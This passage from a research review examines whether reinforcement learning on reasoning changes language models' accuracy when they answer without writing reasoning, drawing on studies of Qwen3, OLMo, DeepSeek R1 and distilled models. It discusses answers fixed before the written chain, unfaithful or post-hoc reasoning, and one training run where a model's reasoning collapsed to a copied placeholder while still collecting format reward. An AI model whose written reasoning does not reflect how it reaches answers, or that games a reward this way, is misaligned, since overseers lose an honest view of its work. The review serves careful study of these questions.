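The table also allows a rough comparison of the models before and after Alibaba's own post-training. With an empty block, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.320 after 30 random-reward steps, and the post-trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.304 after 45 correct-reward steps. With reasoning, they scored 0.615 and 0.853. At 4B, both models were trained for 25 random-reward steps. The base model then scored 0.274 with an empty block and 0.573 with reasoning, while the post-trained model scored 0.280 and 0.870.

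Training raised accuracy with reasoning by 24 to 30 points but left immediate accuracy roughly unchanged. The comparison is inexact because these checkpoints differ from the models Alibaba released by a few dozen steps of GRPO. It also covers all of Alibaba's post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of RL.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested the released Qwen3 pairs on a puzzle instead of mathematics. Four letters sit in four boxes, the prompt lists a number of swaps, and the model has to give the final arrangement. In the direct condition it may write only the answer line. There are 24 arrangements, so guessing is right 4.2% of the time. These are the scores for two swaps, on 300 problems:

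| Model size | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| 1.7B | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| 4B | 0.373 | 0.463 |
| 8B | 0.337 | 0.447 |
| 14B | 0.513 | 0.583 |

At 4B and above, the post-trained models scored 7 to 11 points higher, and the differences at 4B and 8B are more than two standard errors. With four or more swaps, all ten models scored at about chance, which is good evidence that none of them wrote out intermediate steps in the reply.

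However, when Xin compressed the weights of the post-trained 4B model to four bits each, its score fell from 0.463 to 0.377, almost exactly the base model's level. Some of the gain could also come from handling the answer format better, since the 0.6B base model scored below chance. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that turning a base model into a reasoning model necessarily lowers its immediate accuracy.

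### Released models on MATH-500 and AIME

He and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of four released models with filler, without training the models further. This lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, to between 0.13 and 0.33. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, retained the most accuracy.

The other three were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by distillation, so they learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs, not through RL of their own. Their low scores without reasoning therefore aren't evidence of what RL does to a model. Qwen3-32B, which is not one of the distilled models, scored about 0.33, but there is no score from an earlier version to compare this with.

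On AIME, Qwen3-32B scored 0.0% with an empty reasoning block. Filler lowered its accuracy by 82 percentage points on AIME24 and 69 on AIME25. With the first quarter of its reasoning kept, it scored 13.3% on AIME24, and the kept text already contained the correct answer in 15.8% of cases. The model was apparently reading answers from the reasoning text more than working them out.

A model that scores zero on 30 problems could still have a true accuracy of several percent. With a true accuracy of 9%, it would miss all 30 in about one test out of 17. AIME also can't detect a decline from a score of zero, because that is the lowest possible score.

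### RL on multiplication with filler

RL can substantially raise immediate accuracy when the training task is narrow. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B had 114 steps of RL on four-digit multiplication and could write any amount of filler, such as counting or strings of dots. Its baseline accuracy, which the paper contrasts with accuracy after filler, rose from 42.0% to 66.5% during training.

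After training, the model scored 73.62% on 10,000 problems with random numbers as filler before the answer and 73.19% without them, a difference within the noise. So the filler no longer helped, and the model seems to have become better at the multiplication itself. But the model was trained with filler rather than written reasoning, and on the same kind of problem as the test. The result shows that RL can improve answers given without written reasoning, but not that reasoning RL does so as a side effect.

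### Fully open models

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are well suited to filling the gaps in the Qwen3 table, because the institute releases training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses), and finally RL. The institute also trained a separate series, RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model. One RL-Zero model was trained on mathematics, which provides the combination of base model and correct reward that He and colleagues lack.

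The checkpoints are close enough together to show a trend. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) evaluates the 7B Think model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, at 13 points during RL from step 50 to step 1,375, and in its final form. The RL run starts from the DPO model, which therefore serves as step zero. The study used these checkpoints to look for signs of unwanted goals on 76 tasks, not to measure mathematics accuracy.

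Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) came closer to testing immediate answers in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They ran the 7B Think model with an empty thinking block after each of its three training stages. Without the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, by 28% on algebra problems from the MATH benchmark and by 32% on its geometry problems. These no-think scores are not a direct test of immediate answers. The losses also give only the difference between accuracy with and without the reasoning, so they can't establish whether the RL stage raised or lowered accuracy with an empty block.

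Karouzos and colleagues found that 7% to 30% of several test sets, including the algebra and geometry problems, overlapped with the data used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining. A rise in immediate accuracy on MATH could therefore come from memorisation. GSM8K had negligible overlap and would be a safer choice.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed an older OLMo model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of RL, during which its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's hidden states, to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes did little better than chance on the reasoning steps but scored 0.93 at the final answer token, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RL had evidently changed how the model represents its answer, so immediate answers, which come from the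 same kind of position, may have changed too. The probes can't show whether the change made answers better or worse.

A forced-answer series on OLMo would need more than the 500 problems that He and colleagues used. Each checkpoint would have to answer about 1,800 problems for a three-point fall from 30% to equal two standard errors. Fewer would be enough if the experimenters kept the result for every problem and compared the checkpoints problem by problem.

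## Controlled runs that compare training with and without written reasoning

He and colleagues tested each checkpoint with its reasoning deleted, but every model in their table had trained with written reasoning allowed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Qinan Yu and four colleagues at Stanford University and Schmidt Sciences compared training the same starting model with and without written reasoning on 40 tasks. On tasks where the written reasoning ended up having little effect on the answer, the model trained to reason did no better than the one trained to answer directly. Nobody scored the immediate answers of the model trained to reason, but they probably improved as well.

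### The two training runs

Both runs started from the instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of over 100 kinds of problem that a program can grade, such as small sudokus, matrix manipulation and geometry. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that the model sometimes solved before training, and preferred those with more than two possible answers. They trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples per task.

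In the reasoning run, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. In the direct run, it could write none and had to answer immediately. The other training settings were the same.

Without this hard limit, the direct run could easily have become a second reasoning run. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, RL in no-think mode raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME problems from 0.17 to 0.43, but the average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Even with the limit, some ReasoningGym answers, such as a sudoku grid, are many tokens long, so the model can use the first entries when it computes the later ones.

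### Measuring whether the reasoning affects the answer

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a measure of how much a model's answer depends on its chain. Take a question, the chain of T tokens that the model wrote, and its answer y. The experimenters cut the chain after k tokens, force an answer and record pₖ, the probability that the model gives to y. With the whole chain in place, this probability is p_T. Then

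CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(pₖ, p_T) over k = 1, 2, …, T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, y and anything else, so

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

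Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 23 + 6?" with 397 after writing only four tokens of reasoning. The table shows two invented cases.

| Reasoning tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: probability of "397" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | |
| Case 1: divergence | – | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Case 2: probability of "397" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | |
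| Case 2: divergence | – | 0.544 | 0.495 | 0.257 | 0 | 0.324 |

In case 1, the model gives "397" a probability of 0.90 before the first reasoning token, so it would almost always produce "397" as an immediate answer. In case 2, it would almost never do so.

A low CIR doesn't always mean that the answer came before the reasoning. CIR is averaged over the whole chain, so a short decisive passage can have little effect on it. If the probability stayed at 0.02 for the first 18 tokens of a 100-token chain and then jumped to 0.95, CIR would still be just under 0.1. CIR is also low when the model's confidence in its answer stays low. A rise from 0.05 to 0.20 is fourfold, but the divergence is only 0.03.

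The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), helps with the first of these problems. The experimenters remove the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what is left, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers agree. A chain that contains the actual working should score high, so when both SR and CIR are low, the chain is less likely to contain a decisive passage.

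### Results on the 40 tasks

CIR fell during reasoning RL on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17.

Yu and colleagues compared the final accuracy of the two runs. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the reasoning run's accuracy was on average 0.053 lower than the direct run's. On tasks where at least one of the measures ended high, it was on average 0.18 higher. They give no margin of error for these averages, so the 0.053 gap is best read as no advantage from reasoning rather than a real loss.

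On the low-scoring tasks, the direct run, which rewarded immediate answers, achieved about as much as RL that allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Because it rewarded those answers, its gains are not a side effect of reasoning RL.

The two-run comparison covers only the 3B model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, the study reports only CIR and SR. Low values were most common in the 1.5B model, while SR generally rose in the 7B model, so the pattern may be weaker in larger models.

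### What low CIR implies for immediate answers

On a hypothetical task, accuracy with reasoning rises from 30% to 60% during RL, and CIR ends near zero with the model confident in its answers. Cutting the reasoning short then hardly changes the answers, so immediate accuracy after training should also be about 60%. If immediate accuracy was 30% or less before training, it has risen by at least about 30 points.

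This is an inference and could be wrong. Neither the main text nor the appendices report scores for the reasoning-trained model's direct answers.

The "after" figure may be too high because the sum in CIR starts at one reasoning token, inside a thinking block that the model has opened as usual. Skipping the block could lower the score simply because the format is unfamiliar.

The "before" figure may be too low, because written reasoning sometimes makes small models less accurate. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B whether statements about history contained anachronisms. The model was right 77.6% of the time when it answered directly and 67.2% when it reasoned first. In a case like this, RL could raise accuracy with reasoning by ten points without improving immediate answers.

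Filling the gap would take little compute. The direct run at step zero gives the instruct model's immediate-answer accuracy before RL. Testing the finished reasoning model with the direct run's prompt would give the accuracy after RL.

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does report scores from before and after RL, but on a quite different task. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, to reason about a picture, then rate its quality. They scored the ratings by rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also tested the models with each chain of reasoning replaced by filler of the same length. With filler, the 7B model's correlation on one image collection was about 0.65 before RL and 0.89 after RL on training images from the same collection. The 32B model's correlation rose from about 0.59 to 0.81. Models trained on a different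 collection gained less (one 7B model reached about 0.73).

So reasoning RL can improve answers given without any meaningful reasoning. But a model that writes filler first is not quite answering immediately, and rating a picture involves no obvious sequence of steps. Before RL, the 7B model's ratings were better with filler than with its own reasoning, so it had little need to write out its reasoning for this task.

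### Tasks with a shortcut and tasks that need steps

In the ReasoningGym task manipulate_matrix, the model receives a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as deleting a column or mirroring the grid. After RL, the model mostly repeated the list in its written reasoning, with steps such as deleting the third column and changing every 8 to a 6. It never wrote down the resulting grid. Accuracy can still improve, which Yu and colleagues attribute to shortcuts that don't require working through the steps in writing. If they are right, the improvement should largely carry over to immediate answers.

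The contrasting example is advanced_geometry, where the model might have to find the point at which a triangle's altitudes meet. In the main text, RL leads the model to write out slopes and line equations, and both CIR and SR rise. But an appendix reports that both measures fall on this task for the same 3B model, and that its final reasoning chain only advises using the formula. The appendix is mainly about the other models, so this may be an error, but the discrepancy makes advanced_geometry an unreliable example.

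On the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark, RL raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The answers came to depend more on the reasoning, so these results don't show whether immediate-answer accuracy changed. The reasoning can still be flawed. In the sample chain from the trained model, the problem asks for the area of a region that is a square, but the chain describes a triangle and reaches the correct area, 4.5, by a wrong calculation.

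A low CIR also doesn't show that written steps can't help with a task. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, including manipulate_matrix, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a few worked chains from OpenAI's o3-mini before RL. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without these examples and finished at roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with larger numbers of them. CIR reached about 0.4 with either 64 or 512 chains. The 3B model had evidently failed to learn useful reasoning from RL alone.

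This limits which models the inference about immediate answers applies to. Models that have supervised training on reasoning before RL, such as Olmo 3 Think, probably rely more on their written reasoning, so a gain with reasoning is much weaker evidence about their immediate answers.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Models that have had no reasoning RL may still settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox and colleagues studied five instruct models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. On three of the tasks, the probes scored above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 model-task pairs (chance is 0.5). Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction while the model wrote often reversed its answer, and did so more often than an equal push in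 an unrelated direction.

On the fourth task, logical deduction, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also generally helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. A model seems to reach its answer early mainly when it can solve the task without written reasoning.

Low CIR at the end of RL may therefore come partly from the instruct model. This is consistent with the ReasoningGym results, where tasks with low CIR before training tended to have low CIR afterwards (rank correlation of 0.40).

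Reasoning models show similar behaviour. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before such a model had written any reasoning tokens, whether it would call an external tool. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and could read the final answer much earlier in the chain on easy questions than on hard, multi-step ones. Neither study compares a model before and after RL.

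A probe that predicts an answer shortly before it appears in a reasoning chain may be detecting the next few words rather than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined the point just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. A probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. By contrast, for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to identify than the next candidate. CIR avoids this problem with probes because it uses the probability of a forced answer.

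### Reasoning that shrinks during training

If RL teaches a model to do a task without writing out the steps, its written reasoning might become shorter. Singh, Singha and colleagues argue in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) that this happens. They used three RL algorithms (PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE) to train models on multiple-choice programming questions, GSM8K and common-sense questions, rewarding correct final answers. The written reasoning grew longer as accuracy rose, then shortened after accuracy levelled off.

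The paper also claims that the trained models keep their performance when the reasoning is switched off, which would be direct evidence of better immediate answers. It lists accuracy without reasoning among its measurements but reports no such scores from before or after training. Its two lists of models also differ, with a 7B DeepSeek distilled model in one and a 23B one in the other. The claim is weak evidence until someone replicates it. The paper reports that performance on the other two benchmarks fell as the reasoning shortened, so any gain in immediate answers might be limited to the trained task.

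Response length is a poor guide to what a model has internalised. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) finds that GRPO lengthened responses even to questions the model already answered correctly every time. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), reasoning became shorter, but probably because longer reasoning went with more ambitious research ideas, which failed more often when a program tried to run them.

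The runs in which written reasoning disappears are more informative. By the end of RL on futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B's reasoning was just the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions. Once the reasoning had collapsed to this, the reward was in effect training immediate answers. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same collapse in models that read several candidate solutions and produce a final answer. A version trained with no reasoning step was only slightly worse, but the candidate solutions in its prompt already contained much of the working.

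*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which the model stopped writing reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for correct format. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning before RL prevented this, and the resulting model reached about 71% accuracy with coherent reasoning. A model fine-tuned to give the answer directly was still more accurate.

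## Released open models: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and the problem of extra supervised data

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are an imperfect before-and-after comparison for reasoning RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of both models. Both have 671 billion parameters, and only R1 writes long reasoning before it answers. However, DeepSeek trained the two separately from one base model, rather than making R1 by applying RL to the V3 chat model. It also used different supervised examples for each, and some of V3's came from early R1-series models. If V3 and R1 gave immediate answers of different quality, RL would be only one of several possible causes.

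### How the two models are related

DeepSeek describes V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company also published the R1 work in Nature, and the supplement to that article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, confirms that R1 and its sibling R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, sets out the order of the training stages. Together they give this family tree:

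- DeepSeek-V3-Base: pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens
  - DeepSeek-V3, the chat model: supervised fine-tuning on about 1.5 million examples, then RL
  - DeepSeek-R1-Zero: RL with GRPO and no supervised examples
  - A precursor of R1: supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning from R1-Zero and other sources, then GRPO on reasoning tasks
  - DeepSeek-R1: supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then GRPO on a broad mix of prompts, including safety training

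DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base before the large supervised stage, so R1 did not keep the weight changes that reasoning RL had made to its precursor. That RL affected R1 only through the 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek selected from the precursor's outputs. R1 was therefore in effect a distilled model until the last stage, which was the only RL applied directly to its weights and covered more than questions with checkable answers.

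The V3 and R1 branches also exchanged data. R1's 200,000 other examples draw on V3's supervised data. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, DeepSeek also used V3 to filter reasoning examples that simple rules could not verify. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distilling reasoning ability into V3 from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", including R1's habits of checking and reflecting on its work. According to the survey, expert models derived from internal R1 variants wrote the reasoning part of V3's 1.5 million examples.

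The V3 chat model learned from the outputs of RL-trained models and then had its own RL stage, so it is not a model from before reasoning RL. If learning to reason at length changes immediate answers, V3 may already show some of that change, and comparing it with R1 would understate the effect. V3-Base and R1-Zero are a much better pair, since they differ only in RL training.

### Mathematics scores for V3 and R1

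It is unclear whether anyone has published a strict test in which V3 and R1, or V3-Base and R1-Zero, answer the same mathematics questions immediately. The well-known scores all come from tests that allow written working. DeepSeek reports that V3 leads on mathematics among models that don't write long chains of thought, and that it beats OpenAI's o1-preview on MATH-500. V3 has no thinking block, but it can still work through a problem in its reply. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek compares V3 with R1 by subject and on recent mathematics competitions, with R1 reasoning as usual. These scores measure accuracy with reasoning (C), not immediate accuracy (A).

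The closest strict scores in the R1 family are He et al.'s for the distilled Qwen models, which were not themselves trained with RL.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave large models a strict mathematics test in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*. The models had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. Redwood Research also tested open models such as Qwen3-235B, so the same method could be used on DeepSeek's models.

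Because the weights of V3-Base and R1-Zero are public, a tester could go further and use a forced answer. The main expense would be the hardware to run a 671-billion-parameter model.

### The Zero-Thinking study

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested several reasoning models with their reasoning switched off. Most of these models had been trained on R1's outputs. The paper's Zero-Thinking mode places the tag that ends the thinking block directly after the user's input, which makes it a no-think test rather than a test of immediate answers.

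The choice of prompt makes this an even looser measure of immediate-answer accuracy. The main knowledge benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions from many subjects, most with ten answer options. Zhao and colleagues use a "zero-shot chain-of-thought" prompt, which asks for step-by-step work without giving worked examples. They don't print the exact wording. A model in Zero-Thinking mode can follow such an instruction by reasoning in its visible reply, and we can't tell from the score how often this happened.

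The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro in percent. The instruct parent is the model that the developers fine-tuned.

| Model | Training on reasoning | Instruct parent | Thinking on | Zero-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 examples | 54.4 | 39.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 examples | 67.1 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 1,000 examples | 67.1 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 800,000 examples | 70.5 | 71.6 | 41.2 |
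| QwQ-32B | supervised start, then RL | not listed | 72.9 | 48.2 |

The first four models learned to reason only through supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, is the only model in the table trained with large-scale RL. Its accuracy falls by 25 points when its thinking block is closed, but this compares two modes of the finished model, so it doesn't show what RL changed.

The study has no Zero-Thinking result for R1 itself. Zhao and colleagues list R1 among their models but leave it out of the published results tables. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) report that R1 scored 82.5% on MMLU-Pro with thinking on.

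They acknowledge that they could not directly measure what large-scale RL had changed, because the developers had not provided intermediate checkpoints. Instead, they vary how much reasoning the finished model may use and infer the change from that. This method again measures only a gap between modes.

The distilled models are more informative here because their parent models are known. In Zero-Thinking mode, all four score 19 to 38 points below their parents, although none had reasoning RL. If R1 with its thinking block closed turned out to do worse than V3, the supervised examples alone might explain it. In the same mode, QwQ-32B scores about the same as s1.1-32B and slightly higher than OpenThinker-32B. These three models differ in more than their training method, but at this size the scores give no sign that RL hurts no-think accuracy more than supervised examples do.

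These drops probably overstate any loss of ability. An instruct model given a step-by-step prompt writes its working in the reply. A distilled model has learned to put its working in the thinking block, and it may write little or none when that block is closed. Some of the drop would then come from the distilled model writing less working than its parent.

The s1.1-32B results fit this explanation. Its developers fine-tuned it on only 1,000 examples, which is unlikely to erase much of what a 32-billion-parameter model knows. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its reasoning with a summary by GPT-4o, its accuracy rose to 69.6%, slightly above its parent's. GPT-4o may have corrected some mistakes while summarising, but it did not simply supply the answers, because the same substitution raised OpenThinker-7B only from 39.0% to 42.7%.

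The study also provides very little evidence about mathematics. The researchers removed the mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks from LiveBench, their other general benchmark, and reported only an average across all subjects for MMLU-Pro.

### Checkpoints on either side of the RL stage

The most direct way to remove the effect of supervised data is to test the model just before and just after RL, since the training data from before RL is the same for both checkpoints.

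DeepSeek has three intermediate checkpoints of R1, called Dev1 to Dev3, and reports results by training stage on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, in the Nature supplement. The most useful comparison for immediate answers would be R1's precursor before and after its reasoning-focused GRPO stage. R1's last stage would be a poorer test because its safety training could change how readily the model gives a short answer.

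Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 Think, a fully open model, before and after its RL stage, but only in no-think mode, so the amount of visible working may have changed between stages. Even if both checkpoints were forced to answer immediately, comparing them would not show whether any improvement required RL. A model practises on thousands of problems during RL, and its immediate answers might improve because it has become familiar with that kind of problem. Supervised training on the same problems might have the same effect.

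### RL straight from the base model

When RL starts from a base model, as it did for R1-Zero with V3-Base, no supervised stages separate the two models. Yue and colleagues studied smaller pairs like this, built from Qwen2.5 base models, but scored the answers the models gave after writing out their reasoning.

Results from such a pair still depend on the pretraining data. DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It also concluded that V3-Base must have been trained on many worked solutions, because the data contained so much mathematics and code. RL could then strengthen behaviors the base model had already learned.

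Both models have the same pretraining, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but it does make the result harder to generalise. A base model that had seen fewer worked solutions might need to change more during RL, which could affect its immediate answers differently.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages, and that DeepSeek added the supervised stages of R1 to fix this. In a free-form test, a grader might mark down a correct answer for its presentation, but this is less likely when the forced answer is a single number.

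### A supervised control on the same questions

Researchers can separate the effect of RL from the effect of training on the same questions by using supervised fine-tuning to train a second copy of the starting model on those questions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and the 7,500 training questions of the MATH benchmark.

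They first trained one copy with GRPO. For the control, they sampled 256 responses to each training question from the untrained model, kept up to eight correct ones and fine-tuned the model on those. They also fine-tuned models on correct responses from the RL-trained copy. All scores below are percentages, measured with written reasoning.

| Model | Training questions | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.0 | 62.6 |
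| Starting model, fine-tuned on its own correct responses | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| RL-trained model | 80.9 | 74.8 |
| RL-trained model, fine-tuned on its own correct responses | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Starting model, fine-tuned on the RL-trained model's responses | 80.5 | 74.2 |

Training on the questions, even with correct solutions, raised accuracy on new problems by less than one point, while RL raised it by twelve points. Kim and colleagues report similar trends for Qwen2.5-3B.

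In the last row, a model that never had RL gained almost as much as the RL-trained one by imitating its responses, so supervised examples can pass most of the benefit of RL from one model to another. This is how R1 acquired its precursor's reasoning and how V3 acquired some of its own from the R1 series. Knowing which training stages used RL therefore doesn't tell us how much of a model's behaviour comes from RL.

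Kim and colleagues found that responses after RL were not noticeably longer and did not use words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more often. The model seems to have become better at the steps it wrote rather than writing more of them. That might also improve immediate answers, but they did not test this. Forcing the five models in the table to answer immediately would show whether RL has an effect that practice does not.

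Such a test would be more useful if it kept the result for every question, because an average can hide opposite changes. Kim and colleagues grouped the MATH-500 problems by how often the starting model had solved them in 256 tries. After RL, 83% of the problems it had solved 65 to 128 times moved above 128, while 17% of those it had solved one to four times dropped to zero. Their explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a hard question when every response in the group is wrong, while updates from easier questions can make the rare correct answers to the hard one even rarer. If immediate answers follow the same pattern, RL could make them more reliable on easy problems and less accurate on hard ones.

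The control is an imperfect match. GRPO makes wrong responses less probable, whereas the fine-tuned copy was trained only on correct ones. GRPO also sampled new responses throughout training, while the fine-tuning set was fixed at the start. Either difference could account for some of the eleven-point gap between the two copies.

### Distilled models as a data-only arm

DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 and Llama models, without RL, on about 800,000 examples that it had curated with R1. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with RL and compared it with the distilled models in the Nature supplement. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that DeepSeek found distillation worked better than its attempts at direct RL on smaller models. These results are for answers given after reasoning. Comparing forced answers from a distilled model,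 its RL-trained counterpart and their common starting point would show whether the two kinds of training affect immediate answers differently.

The examples are a problem because they teach more than a way of reasoning. Kim and colleagues compared DeepSeek's released distilled model with one they trained only on a teacher's responses to questions the starting model could sometimes solve. Both became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's model could solve a meaningfully larger set of problems than before at least once in 256 tries. They attribute this to new knowledge in the 800,000 examples.

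New knowledge is a particular problem for a test of immediate answers, because a model with no room to work can still use a formula or standard result it has memorised. A distilled model could therefore give better immediate answers for a reason that has little to do with learning to reason, which would make RL look worse by comparison. The model that Kim and colleagues trained on the restricted set of questions would be a fairer data-only arm, because its training examples add much less knowledge.

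## Released open models: Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and what no-think scores contain

In no-think mode, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models score much higher on mathematics than its older Qwen2.5 instruct models, which are not reasoning models. This gap is not evidence that reasoning RL improves immediate answers, mainly because no-think replies nearly always contain written working. The two generations also differ in much more than RL, and most Qwen3 models had no reasoning RL of their own.

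### What changed between the generations

Alibaba's Qwen team describes the models in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 18 trillion tokens | about 36 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 29 | 119 |
| Layers, 7B and 8B models | 28 | 36 |
| Layers, 32B models | 64 | 64 |
| Base model on MATH, 7B and 8B | 49.8% | 60.8% |
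| Base model on MATH, 32B | 57.7% | 61.6% |

Part of the extra text is a separate pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. Alibaba also used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code for Qwen3. Before any post-training, the Qwen3 8B model scored 11 points higher on MATH than its 7B predecessor. The models could write out their reasoning on that test, but a base model that has seen more worked problems may well give better immediate answers too.

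Qwen3-8B is also deeper than Qwen2.5-7B, with 36 layers instead of 28. A forward pass through more layers can do more steps in sequence, so Qwen3-8B might give better immediate answers for that reason alone. The 32B models have the same number of layers, so comparing them is fairer.

Qwen2.5-Instruct is also an imperfect "before" model. Its supervised examples include step-by-step mathematics solutions. Alibaba then used DPO on about 150,000 pairs of responses, preferring responses that passed checks such as answer matching over those that failed. This already rewarded correct answers after written working. A final GRPO stage used a learned reward model, trained on preferences for qualities such as truthfulness and conciseness. After these stages, the 7B model scored 75.5% on MATH, up from 49.8%.

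### Which Qwen3 models had reasoning RL

Only the two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through Alibaba's full post-training process:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning, much of it from Alibaba's earlier reasoning model QwQ-32B. The team removed questions that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could answer correctly without written reasoning.
2. Reasoning RL with GRPO on 3,995 problems. In 170 steps, the 235B model's score on AIME24 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
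3. Thinking Mode Fusion, a supervised stage that mixes responses with and without a filled thinking block.
4. General RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the switch between modes.

Alibaba made the other six models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B) by distillation. It first trained each one on responses that larger models had generated in both modes. Each model then generated its own responses, and Alibaba trained it to match the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Alibaba found that distillation worked better than the four-stage process and took a tenth of the computing time.

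Any difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B is therefore not a direct effect of reasoning RL, although Qwen3-8B may have picked up some of RL's effects from its teachers. The gains on Xin's letter-swapping puzzle likewise came from distillation, not directly from RL, because the post-trained models there all had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

The fusion stage also affects how we should interpret forced answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that Qwen3 models were trained to respond directly after an empty thinking block, so such a block is more familiar to them than to a model that always reasoned in training. But the no-think examples covered coding, creative writing, role-play and other tasks as well as mathematics, and giving a full reply differs from giving a bare number after "Final Answer".

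### What Qwen3 writes in no-think mode

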